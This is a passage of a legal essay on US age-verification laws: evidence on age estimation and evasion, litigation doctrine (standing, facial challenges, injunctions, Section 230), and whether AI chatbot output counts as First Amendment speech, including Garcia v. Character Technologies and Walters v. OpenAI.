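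An adult who fails the estimate can still get in by passing the second check. With a challenge age of 25, 8,280 adults and 9,840 minors would have to take that check, 18,120 people in all. Compared with asking all 100,000 people for a document from the start, estimation would spare about 82,000 from showing ID but let in about 160 minors.

### Lower age limits

Much of this evidence concerns an age limit of 18, but many social media laws set the limit at 14 or 16. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial is more relevant to those laws because the government ran it while preparing to bar under-16s from social media. The government said in 2025 that the trial had assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and found age checks practical and achievable. *Part A*, the trial's main report, concluded that they can be "private, robust and effective."

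But according to Biometric Update, the trial also found that estimates are especially uncertain in a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, and that systems "consistently underperformed" at a limit of 13. Identity Week quotes the trial's conclusion that some wrong refusals are inevitable and that users will need another way to prove their age. According to Rijo, Ofcom has said that current methods separate adults from minors reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

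On NIST's visa photographs, the best algorithm's average error was smaller for children than for adults, so software isn't necessarily worse at estimating children's ages in absolute terms. The difficulty comes from the buffer added to the legal limit to allow for errors. If the limit is 16 and the buffer is three years, a site has to ask most people who look under 19 for proof of age. Many of them may lawfully use the site, but 16-year-olds are much less likely than adults to have a driver's license or a credit card to prove their age.

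John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. The group complained that the evidence contradicted some of the favorable claims in the preliminary report.

### Behavior after the state laws

Even an age check that works perfectly on one site may do little for children who go to another. By January 2026, 25 states had active age-verification laws for pornography, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Because these laws took effect at different times, researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not.

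In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues (2025) used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state over time. They compared each state that had a law with a weighted mix of states that did not. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions, so that the result would not depend on any single choice. Three months after the laws, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply were up 48%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be somewhere else, were up 24%.

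These percentages have different starting points, so the rise in searches for the second site does not mean it gained nearly everyone the first one lost. Google Trends doesn't record age, so adults who didn't want to upload a license could account for much of the shift, perhaps most of it. Some people who searched for a VPN also may not have used one.

Pornhub, the largest site to comply, did so in many states by blocking everyone there instead of checking ages. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Reddit that had to account for these laws, cites a report that Pornhub had become unavailable in 23 states by February 2026. The fall in searches therefore reflects the effect of a popular site leaving a state more than how people respond to an age check. For adults in those states, the effect is closer to the ban that Justice Clarence Thomas said Texas had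 not imposed, although the company chose to leave.

Visitors can also use a VPN to avoid a state's age checks if a site applies them only to people who appear to be in that state. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites under European rules and found only two that checked age wherever the visitor seemed to be. Lawmakers in some places are already discussing VPN bans, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026). A ban would also burden the many people who use VPNs for other purposes, such as reaching their employers' systems.

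### Breaches of identity data

The chat platform Discord disclosed in October 2025 that hackers had compromised a customer support vendor. Discord said the breach might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the vendor had used to review appeals about age. A platform that mainly estimates users' ages can therefore still accumulate a valuable collection of IDs from people who dispute the estimates.

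A much larger breach came to light in September 2026. IDScan, a Louisiana company, scans licenses at entertainment venues, car rental offices and cannabis shops, and stores the scans in its cloud. Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*, reported that a dark web marketplace had been selling access to the scans. IDScan estimates that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people, far fewer than the 153 million scans offered, according to Whittaker (2026), in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. IDScan told Illinois officials that the hackers had access for about five months. The headline of Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) gives the period as more than a year.

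IDScan's customers were checking cards in person, but their scanners kept the data. The breach therefore weakens the claim that online age checks are uniquely dangerous, which opponents often support by contrasting them with a clerk who glances at a card and forgets it. It also complicates Thomas's reasoning, because the in-person checks he relied on may now leave a permanent copy.

A company that deletes documents at once has much less data to lose. Texas forbids websites and verification companies to keep identifying information. But the Australian trial found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, Biometric Update reported. The trial warned that this could lead companies to collect and keep data unnecessarily.

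### How courts would use this evidence

Almost none of this evidence matters under rational-basis review, and only a little more of it matters under intermediate scrutiny. If a challenger proves that 160 of 10,000 minors pass the check and that others move to foreign sites, the state will answer that the law still stops the rest on sites that comply. Thomas's opinion suggests that this is enough. Evidence about stored documents could matter more, because keeping a copy of a license after the check does not protect children. A law that required companies to keep copies might therefore be vulnerable, though the state could argue that it needs them to prove the checks took place.

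Under strict scrutiny, the same numbers could decide the case. If a state accepts only documents, challengers will propose facial age estimation with a document as backup. In the example above, the state would have to justify demanding ID from the 82,000 people who could otherwise avoid it. It could reply that a document check would let in fewer minors than the 160 who get past estimation. That may well be true, but the state would have to prove it, and the NIST figures cover only estimation. There isn't yet a settled way to compare the two methods. McConvey (2026), in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis*, reported in September that the international standard for comparing them was still a public draft.

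The state would also have to address evasion. Users' shift to noncompliant sites suggests that the law achieves less than its sponsors hoped, which makes filters on children's devices look better. The state could respond that checks on every device or in every app store are hard to evade, but those checks would also burden people who only want an app with no restricted content, such as a calculator.

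Age estimation works fairly well at 18, the age limit in pornography laws, which now face only intermediate scrutiny. It works much less well at 14 or 16, the limits that social media laws often use, and most courts that have ruled on those laws have applied strict scrutiny, which demands stronger evidence.

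## Who may sue, on what grounds, and how much of a law a court can block

A court will weigh evidence about age checks only if someone with a right to sue brings a case against an official who enforces the law, and the available facts can support the type of challenge they bring. In the Ohio social media case, one of the three appeals judges cast the deciding vote without ruling on whether the law violated the First Amendment.

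### Standing to assert someone else's rights

A plaintiff in federal court must have *standing*, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A trade association can sue for its members if the members could have sued on their own, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. Ohio accepted that NetChoice met this test but disputed whether NetChoice could also assert the rights of the children who use its members' sites.

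Courts usually refuse to let one party assert another's rights. They make an exception if the two have a close relationship and something hinders the person whose rights are at stake from suing. The Supreme Court applies these conditions more leniently in First Amendment cases, because people may censor themselves instead of going to court.

In the Ohio case, which produced three opinions, Judges Eric Clay and Alice Batchelder both held that NetChoice could not assert minors' rights because its interests conflicted with the minors' interests. NetChoice's members profit from the attention and contracts that Ohio said were harming children. Clay doubted that "a well-informed, rational Child" would necessarily reject the law's protections.

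A majority therefore agreed on the result and its main reason, but not on a single legal test. Clay weighed several factors and called the conflict *sui generis*, or one of a kind. He did not expect the same outcome where the interests of a platform and its speakers were better aligned. Batchelder rejected his balancing and thought a plaintiff could almost never assert the rights of people whose interests opposed its own. A later panel could follow the result on similar facts and still disagree about how far it extends.

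Judge Kevin Ritz, dissenting, compared NetChoice to the alcohol vendor in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). Oklahoma let women buy beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, and the Supreme Court allowed the vendor to assert the young men's right to equal treatment. The vendor also had a profit motive, and there was evidence that drinking harmed her customers. Batchelder answered that the justices had not discussed conflicting interests in *Craig*. But almost any law protecting customers from a seller creates such a conflict, so Batchelder's rule could bar sellers from many cases that they are the most likely to bring. Ritz also listed other courts that had let NetChoice assert its users' rights, including the Fifth Circuit.

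One solution is to add a minor as a plaintiff. Two minors joined the Texas app store case under their initials, suing through adults. Ritz worried about the expense and about young speakers' anonymity, which initials only partly protect. Parental-consent laws add a further difficulty, because a child normally needs an adult's help to sue, and a teenager whose parents refuse consent is probably the least likely to get that help from them.

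An association may find it easier to assert adults' rights than minors'. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court let booksellers argue that a display law would deter adult customers from entering an adults-only section. Batchelder distinguished that case from the Ohio case partly because the booksellers were not asserting minors' rights. That distinction should help a company challenge an identity check that every adult must pass.

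### Facial challenges after *Moody*

A plaintiff can challenge a law *as applied*, meaning as it affects particular people or conduct, or bring a *facial challenge* to the law as a whole. Outside the First Amendment, one valid application is normally enough to defeat a facial challenge. The threshold for plaintiffs is lower in speech cases, as the Supreme Court explained in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a case about Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts.

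A court must first work out everything the law covers. It must then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and compare them with the rest. The law fails only if its unconstitutional applications "substantially outweigh its constitutional ones." The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not made this comparison.

Suppose a state requires a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can use any of ten kinds of service: social feeds, video sites, discussion forums, blogs, book-review sites, news comment sections, private messaging, email, online marketplaces and ride-hailing apps. The evidence might lead to any of these results:

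| Kinds of service where the law is unconstitutional | Kinds where it is constitutional | Kinds with too little evidence to tell | Likely result of a facial challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | The law fails |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | Uncertain, but probably the law stands |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | The law stands on Batchelder's approach |

The second row is uncertain because the test has no agreed unit. Social feeds might have a hundred times as many users as book-review sites, so a judge who gave each kind of service equal weight would miss most of the burden. But Batchelder read *Moody* as forbidding a judge to examine only the feeds and assume that everything else is similar.

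In the third row, the challenger wins on every service it has examined but loses the case because it left others unexamined. Batchelder thought NetChoice had made this mistake in Ohio. After *Moody*, the trial judge had asked whether to reopen evidence-gathering, and NetChoice, which had litigated *Moody*, said the record was sufficient.

How much of a law a court can block can also depend on whose rights it counts. Batchelder's distinction between curated feeds and private messages makes little difference to a 15-year-old who cannot get a parent's consent and may be shut out of both. Ritz counted users' rights and concluded that the Ohio law raised the same First Amendment issue everywhere it applied. Batchelder acknowledged that minors' rights might make the analysis more uniform, but she had already excluded them on standing grounds, which made the facial challenge harder to win.

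Only Batchelder rejected NetChoice's First Amendment claim for failing the *Moody* test. Clay saw no need to fully compare the law's constitutional and unconstitutional applications because he thought NetChoice had not shown a single unconstitutional one. Ritz thought the comparison was possible because Ohio's law, unlike the laws in *Moody*, did not reach services such as email and payments. His reasoning gives legislatures an awkward incentive to cover more services, since doing so can make a facial challenge harder.

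The required record can take years to build. Masnick and Gellis report in *Facial challenge* that the Florida half of *Moody* returned to Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked the law in 2021. In June 2026, after the parties had exchanged evidence, he refused both sides' requests for judgment without a trial. He refused even though he found one provision "literally impossible" to obey because it forbade platforms to place posts by or about candidates either above or below other posts.

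An as-applied challenge requires proof of fewer facts but blocks less of the law. In *Doe v. Burlew* (2026), the Sixth Circuit considered a law that made registered sex offenders display their full names on social media. The law might be unconstitutional as applied to someone posting anonymously about politics but constitutional as applied to someone sending anonymous messages to children. A court can protect the first person while leaving the law in force for the second. An AI company could challenge a refusal law as applied to one product, without proving how the law affects every other chatbot and image generator.

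### Orders that apply during the case

A law can operate for years before a court makes a final decision, so challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction. If they get one, the state often asks an appeals court for a stay. In the app store case, the Fifth Circuit applied the usual test for a stay, which comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009) and has four factors:

- whether the party asking for the stay has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
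- whether that party will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
- whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
- where the public interest lies.

When a court considers a preliminary injunction, both sides can claim irreparable harm almost automatically. The Fifth Circuit said that a state "necessarily suffers" irreparable harm when a court blocks its statute, and it treated the interests of Texas and the public as the same. For challengers, the Supreme Court has long treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable. The side likely to win the case will therefore often win the dispute over the injunction as well.

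*NetChoice v. Fitch* was an exception for at least one justice. Mississippi passed its social media law in 2024, after a teenager was sexually extorted on Instagram and died by suicide. The law requires age verification and parental consent, and platforms can face criminal penalties and fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Judge Halil Suleyman Ozerden blocked its enforcement against several NetChoice members, but the Fifth Circuit suspended his order on July 17, 2025, while the state appealed.

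NetChoice complained to the Supreme Court that no judge had yet explained why Mississippi's law was constitutional. The state replied that the law had applied to other sites for more than a year, and that NetChoice had not identified anyone complaining about access to those sites. Howe reports in *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children's access to social media* that the justices left the law in force on August 14 without giving reasons.

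Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order even though he thought NetChoice was likely to prove that enforcement would violate its members' First Amendment rights. He found that NetChoice had not shown that the harm to its members during the case outweighed the benefit to the state. His vote shows why an interim order is a poor guide to what the justices think of a law. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rule that losing free speech is an irreparable harm, though irreparable harm alone doesn't entitle a challenger to relief.

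The Supreme Court said even less about the Texas app store law. *SEAT v. Paxton* (2026), issued on July 6, is a single sentence denying the student plaintiffs' request to lift the Fifth Circuit's stay. *Computer & Communications Indus. Assn. v. Paxton* (2026) denies a trade association's request in the same words. Neither order records a dissent, but that does not prove that all nine justices agreed.

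The orders let Texas enforce the law for now. They do not decide whether app downloads are commercial speech, the age check is constitutional, or the Fifth Circuit applied the right test. The justices might have thought Texas would win, the challengers had not proved enough harm, or the trial judge had blocked too much of the law. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) reported that the lawsuits were continuing in the lower courts. The trade association, CCIA (2026), described the ruling as allowing enforcement until a lower court fully decides the case.

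In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the justices wrote that interim orders should inform how lower courts handle similar requests, though they do not conclusively decide the merits. A state defending a comparable law can therefore cite the July orders when it seeks a stay, but they are much weaker support for arguing that the law is constitutional.

For companies and users, the interim order may matter more than the final one. An injunction blocked COPA from the start, and it never took effect. Under the Texas orders, app stores must check ages while the case continues. Even if the challengers eventually win, a court can't undo every disclosure of personal data or make up for the months a teenager went without an app.

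### Who gets the benefit of an injunction

On June 27, 2025, the day it upheld the Texas pornography law, the Supreme Court also decided *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* Several judges had barred the government from enforcing an executive order on birthright citizenship anywhere in the country. The Court held, 6–3, that such *universal injunctions*, which bar enforcement against anyone, including people who are not parties to the case, likely exceed federal courts' authority. A judge may still give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if it also benefits others.

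The Fifth Circuit applied *CASA* to the app store law and thought any injunction should protect only the student plaintiffs and CCIA's "identified members." In Ohio, the trial judge had blocked the whole law for everyone. Ritz would have upheld the ruling but limited the injunction to NetChoice, its members and those members' users. NetChoice did not seriously argue for an injunction broader than its covered members.

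A company outside the association could therefore remain subject to a law that a judge has found unconstitutional on its face. It could cite the ruling in its own suit, but one trial judge's decision does not bind another. Joining the association may be cheaper than suing, but the company may have to be publicly named as a member to be protected. *CASA* did not rule out class actions, so plaintiffs can also try to sue for a whole class if they meet the separate requirements.

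A narrow injunction can hurt the plaintiffs later, as the Mississippi case shows. Judge Ozerden's injunction protected only certain NetChoice members, which allowed the state to argue that a year of enforcement against other sites had caused no identified complaints.

The effect of a narrow injunction also depends on who the plaintiffs are. CCIA's *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) describes members that run app stores and members that develop apps. An order protecting a major app store would unavoidably reach its customers too, and could spare millions of them from age checks. If the order protected only two teenagers, it would be much more awkward to carry out, because the store would have to identify them to exempt them from the checks.

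Judges can also limit relief by *severing* an invalid provision and leaving the rest in force. The Texas app store act directs them to do this, and the Fifth Circuit faulted the trial judge for blocking the entire act instead. Another Texas law requires companies to filter content for minors. In July 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel upheld only part of the block on that law, but the full court has since agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

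### Laws that private people enforce

These suits name a state official because the Constitution generally protects states from lawsuits in federal court. Under *Ex parte Young* (1908), a plaintiff can instead ask a judge to stop an official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. This works against Ohio's social media law because only the attorney general can sue violators.

Utah's 2023 age-check law for pornography let private individuals sue websites for damages but gave the attorney general no comparable role. The Free Speech Coalition sued the attorney general and the public safety commissioner, whose department ran the state's digital driver's license program. A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2023 because neither official enforced the law, and the Tenth Circuit affirmed in 2024. Neither court decided whether the age check was constitutional.

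The Supreme Court had allowed much of this strategy in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021). A Texas law let almost anyone sue people who performed or assisted certain abortions. The justices held that clinics could not block the law in advance by suing the attorney general or the judges and clerks who would handle the private suits. But they let a claim proceed against some medical licensing officials, who appeared to have enforcement powers.

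A website can still raise the First Amendment as a defense when someone sues it. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the amendment limits a state's libel law even in a suit for damages, because a court is applying the state's rule. But the website must first break the law, wait for a suit, and pay for its defense without knowing how many more plaintiffs will follow. Many operators would probably comply instead, or leave the state, as Pornhub did in Utah.

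The choice of who enforces an AI statute affects whether a developer can challenge it before complying. If only the attorney general can sue, the developer can sue the attorney general and may get an injunction before changing its product. If only users can sue, the developer may have to change the product or wait for a claim. If both can sue, the developer can still seek an injunction against the attorney general, but it would not necessarily stop users' claims.

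### Vagueness

Challengers usually also claim that the law is too vague. Due process requires a law to give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, and to limit officials' discretion enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts demand more precision when a law restricts speech or carries criminal penalties. Both factors helped the challengers of the Communications Decency Act in 1997.

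Ohio's law has only civil penalties. NetChoice argued that companies could not tell whether children were "reasonably anticipated" to use a site, because the law lists eleven optional factors but gives no guidance on weighing them. Clay agreed that the law might be vague for some operators, but reasoned that Goodreads, the book-review site, could not plausibly claim to be unsure because it hosts discussions among teenagers and features books written for them. Batchelder thought the factors were irrelevant because the standard they helped to apply was clear enough.

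The two judges also differed over the test for vagueness. Clay required NetChoice to show that the law was vague in all its applications. Batchelder doubted that this rule had survived a 2015 Supreme Court decision, but she thought NetChoice lost anyway. A company in a borderline position would have a better claim than an association whose best-known members are plainly covered. Ohio's grace period would not help such a company much, as Clay acknowledged. The state has to give notice and 90 days to fix a violation only to companies already in "substantial compliance," which the law does not define.

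### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which survived the 1997 ruling, can defeat a state law without any First Amendment analysis. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider," and it overrides inconsistent state laws. If a state fined a forum for hosting a user's post about fasting, the forum would have a strong Section 230 defense. The defense is less clear against an age-check requirement, because the forum could comply without removing or editing the post.

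It is also doubtful that the statute protects AI-generated output. It defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. If a chatbot writes a new paragraph about fasting, its operator seems at least partly responsible for developing it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument that text composed by AI would not be protected, though his remark was not a ruling.

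The operator could reply that the user supplied the request, or that the system only summarized somebody else's page. That argument is strongest when the output is close to a quotation, as when a search tool reproduces a sentence from a website, and much weaker when the system generates an original meal plan for the user.

A developer's Section 230 defense can also conflict with its First Amendment defense. The first depends on the information having come from someone else, while under the second the developer may want to argue that the output is its own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it from a suit over videos recommended to a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a dangerous challenge. Other courts have read Section 230 more generously,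 but an AI developer would be unwise to assume that the two defenses reinforce each other.

### Federal preemption and the Commerce Clause

*Preemption* is the broader rule that valid federal law, but not a pending bill, overrides conflicting state law. A challenger can argue that a federal statute expressly displaces state rules, that a company can't obey both laws, or that the state law obstructs what Congress intended.

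For children's websites, the main federal law that might preempt state rules is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before certain sites collect personal information from children under 13 and overrides inconsistent state liability. A company could argue that Congress set the age at 13, so a state may not require consent for older children. The state would answer that the federal law does not regulate sites' dealings with 14-year-olds, and that a company can easily follow both rules. The state's argument seems stronger, because a state rule can be stricter than the federal one without being inconsistent with it.

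The Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts also read it as a limit on state laws that obstruct that trade. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge used this limit to block a New York law against sending sexual material to minors online. People posting from other states could not keep New Yorkers from seeing their material, so New York was in effect regulating the whole internet.

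That argument is weaker today because websites can estimate where a visitor is, though VPNs make the estimates less reliable. The Supreme Court also narrowed the underlying doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs. Most of the affected farms were in other states, but the justices refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how those farms operated.

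An AI developer could argue that one state's rules would force it to retrain a model that people use everywhere. After *Ross*, that argument would be stronger if the developer showed that the law favors local companies or that its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. If the developer could instead put a filter on the version it offers in that state, a judge might see nationwide retraining as the developer's own choice.

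## Whether the output of an AI system counts as speech

The age-verification cases concerned magazines, videos, games and posts that people had made, so courts could mostly assume that speech was at stake. A chatbot generates its own replies, and nobody at the company that runs it chooses the words. American courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects those replies.

Courts apply the stricter tests only if an AI system's output counts as speech. Suppose a state requires every chatbot to refuse requests for instructions on fasting longer than 24 hours. If the chatbot's answers are speech, the law is content-based, like the age check for fasting websites, and would probably face strict scrutiny. If the answers are not speech and the law burdens nobody else's speech, a judge would apply rational-basis review and uphold the law without requiring evidence from the state.

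### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk with chatbots that play characters, and he talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She alleged, among other things, that the app's design was defective.

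In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the beer vendor in *Craig v. Boren* had asserted her customers' rights. But she wrote that the court was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech at that stage of the case.

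Conway mainly objected that the defendants had not supported their argument. They had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, two settings in which the Supreme Court has protected expression. She wanted to know how a chatbot, which uses a large language model (LLM) to produce text, resembles them. In *Brown*, the justices protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech."

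The defendants could have answered her fairly easily, since a teenager who role-plays with a fictional queen gets a character, dialogue and some plot. The harder problem is that nobody scripted what this queen said to Setzer, whereas a game's writers usually script their characters' lines.

Commentators disagree about what Conway decided. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, describes the order as finding that the outputs "are not protected speech." That overstates the ruling, because Conway only declined to rule for the defendants on that question. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* rightly stresses her qualifier, "at this stage."

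FIRE, a free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal of the question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but Judge Conway declined to allow one, according to EFF. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, though Chelle and Ahmad (2026) noted in *AI Regulation Report* in April that the settlement was not yet final. Conway's order does not bind other judges.

### Justice Barrett's question

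Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, the 2024 content-moderation case. Barrett considered a platform that writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular position. The algorithm carries out a choice that people at the company made, so the removal is expressive. She then imagined owners who "hand the reins" to an AI tool and ask it to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a language model works out what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this second example.

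Barrett's remarks support that conclusion only weakly. She raised a question without answering it, and she was discussing a tool that removes other people's posts, where the platform expresses itself only by choosing what to exclude. A chatbot produces sentences for people to read, so the reader may have a claim even if nobody at the company chose the words.

In August 2026, a federal judge went further than Barrett did in again refusing to block California's law on personalized feeds for minors. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that predictive algorithms showing "interesting" content aren't protected speech. A state could argue that a chatbot likewise predicts what its user wants. But a chatbot's answer about fasting communicates something even if a prediction produced it, whereas the order of posts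 in a feed communicates little by itself.

### The developer's expression

The best-known argument for protection is *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson. They accept that AI systems have no constitutional rights, but argue that the output still deserves protection because of the rights of the people who create the systems, use them to speak, or read what they produce. They put more weight on users' rights than on creators'.

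The creators' claim that an AI system's output is their speech rests on the choices they make in developing it. They select training data, have people rate sample answers, and write instructions about tone and forbidden topics. These choices influence every answer, much as a newspaper's editorial policy influences articles that its owner never reads.

Law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when a system like ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Video game designers have something particular to convey, but developers build a general chatbot to be able to produce almost any statement, including many they have never considered and would reject.

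Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, made a cruder version of the argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), calling the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation." That alone proves little, because people can use a statistical process to carry out a choice, as Barrett's first platform does. Salib's version is better because it concerns who chose the message. He seems right about a strange sentence nobody foresaw, but less right about a trait the company trained deliberately. If a developer trains its chatbot to present several views on abortion, and a state orders it to present one, the state overrides a decision people made.

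Developers can also cite three older decisions on software. In the 1990s, the federal government required a license to export encryption software and treated posting the code online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the rule. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is expressive and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place.

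In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but added that courts should also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it communicated.

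*Bernstein* and *Junger* apply more clearly to an engineer's training script than to a chatbot's reply, because both concerned text that a person had written for others to read. *Corley* may help the states, since a law requiring chatbots to refuse to write working malware could be treated as regulating function. That argument is much weaker for fasting instructions, which have no effect until a person reads them and decides to follow them.

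### The user's expression

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot for a letter opposing a new road, supplies the arguments, corrects the draft and sends it to the city council. The letter is her speech, just as it would be if a human assistant had drafted it. EFF argues that chatbot output is generally the user's speech because the user's instructions help determine it. Courts also protect the means of speaking. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

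But a user may contribute very little to the output. Someone who asks how long a person can safely fast has expressed only the question, and the answer is no more her expression than a librarian's answer would be.

The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief in *Garcia* arguing that chatbot output lacks human intent. It compared the First Amendment to copyright law, which denies protection to work that no human created. The comparison isn't convincing, because copyright determines who may control a text, and the First Amendment protects a great deal of text that nobody owns. For example, a state could not ban *Hamlet* from bookshops on the ground that nobody holds its copyright.

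The clinic also argued that a judge needs a factual record before deciding the question. This argument is more persuasive, at least for the user's claim, because how much of an output came from the user depends on the conversation.

### The listener's right to receive information

People may have a right to read something even if its source has no right to say it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) relies on Justice William Brennan's concurrence, which noted that the foreign governments sending the mail had doubtful claims, but that the addressees were asserting their own rights.

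Dobson Santiago also cites *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices and stressed consumers' interest in the information. Under this approach, a court asks whether the text meant something to its reader, without having to decide whether the machine spoke.

To show that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, Conway cited a case in which the Eleventh Circuit refused to consider a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat. Dobson Santiago points out that the refusal does not settle whether somebody who wanted to hear the cat had a claim.

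A state's best reply comes from the pharmacy case, where the Court wrote that "freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker." Pharmacists wanted to advertise their prices, and the foreign governments wanted Americans to read their propaganda. A chatbot's defender could call the developer the willing speaker, but this raises the question again of whether the developer is speaking at all. The defender could also argue that the company only needs to be willing to supply the text. Neither decision settles whether that is enough, because people wrote the words in both cases.

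Supporters of First Amendment protection for AI output rely heavily on warnings about what a government could do without it. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that a state could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) likewise argues that the country is better off treating AI output as speech than letting the government decide which outputs to allow. The Supreme Court has forbidden viewpoint discrimination even within unprotected categories such as obscenity, as Justice Elena Kagan noted in *Chiles v. Salazar*. But that rule might not apply if a court decides that AI output isn't speech at all.

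Protection could also go too far. Dobson Santiago cites the legal scholars Genevieve Lakier and Jack Balkin, who worry that companies will use the First Amendment to escape ordinary economic regulation. If a customer's wish to read something always triggered strict scrutiny, a company could resist a rule on almost any product that displays words. He would protect ideas and information but leave a system's design open to regulation. He concedes that the two are hard to separate in a chatbot. If a company builds a system to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate, manipulative language, the design defect is what the system tells the teenager.

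### Speech, products and liability

Conway used a similar distinction to decide whether Garcia could bring product liability claims. Courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not cover the guide's contents. Garcia objected to what the characters said, but also to features of the app. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and its characters imitated human habits such as saying "uhm." Conway allowed the product claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

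Treating the app as a product does not settle whether its output is speech. A cookbook whose binding gives off a toxic gas is a defective product, but its recipes are still speech. This distinction between a product and the speech it contains helps a state defend a law requiring a reporting button. It gives little support to a law requiring the app to refuse questions about fasting, because that law applies to the content of the answers.

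Even full protection would leave some room for liability. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* notes that unprotected categories such as defamation and incitement stay unprotected when a chatbot produces the words. In the Bloomberg Government article, law professor Mary Anne Franks added that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. Volokh replied that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that juries should not decide whether such a portrayal is unreasonable. His example is a stronger argument against a broad ban on romanticizing suicide than against liability for a system that replies privately to a particular teenager who has said he is thinking about it.

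In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to a chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI because the output carried no defamatory meaning, Walters could not prove the necessary fault, and he could recover no damages. She did not address whether the output was speech. Her use of a fault standard that comes partly from the First Amendment might suggest that she thought it was, but Walters would have lost on the other two grounds anyway.

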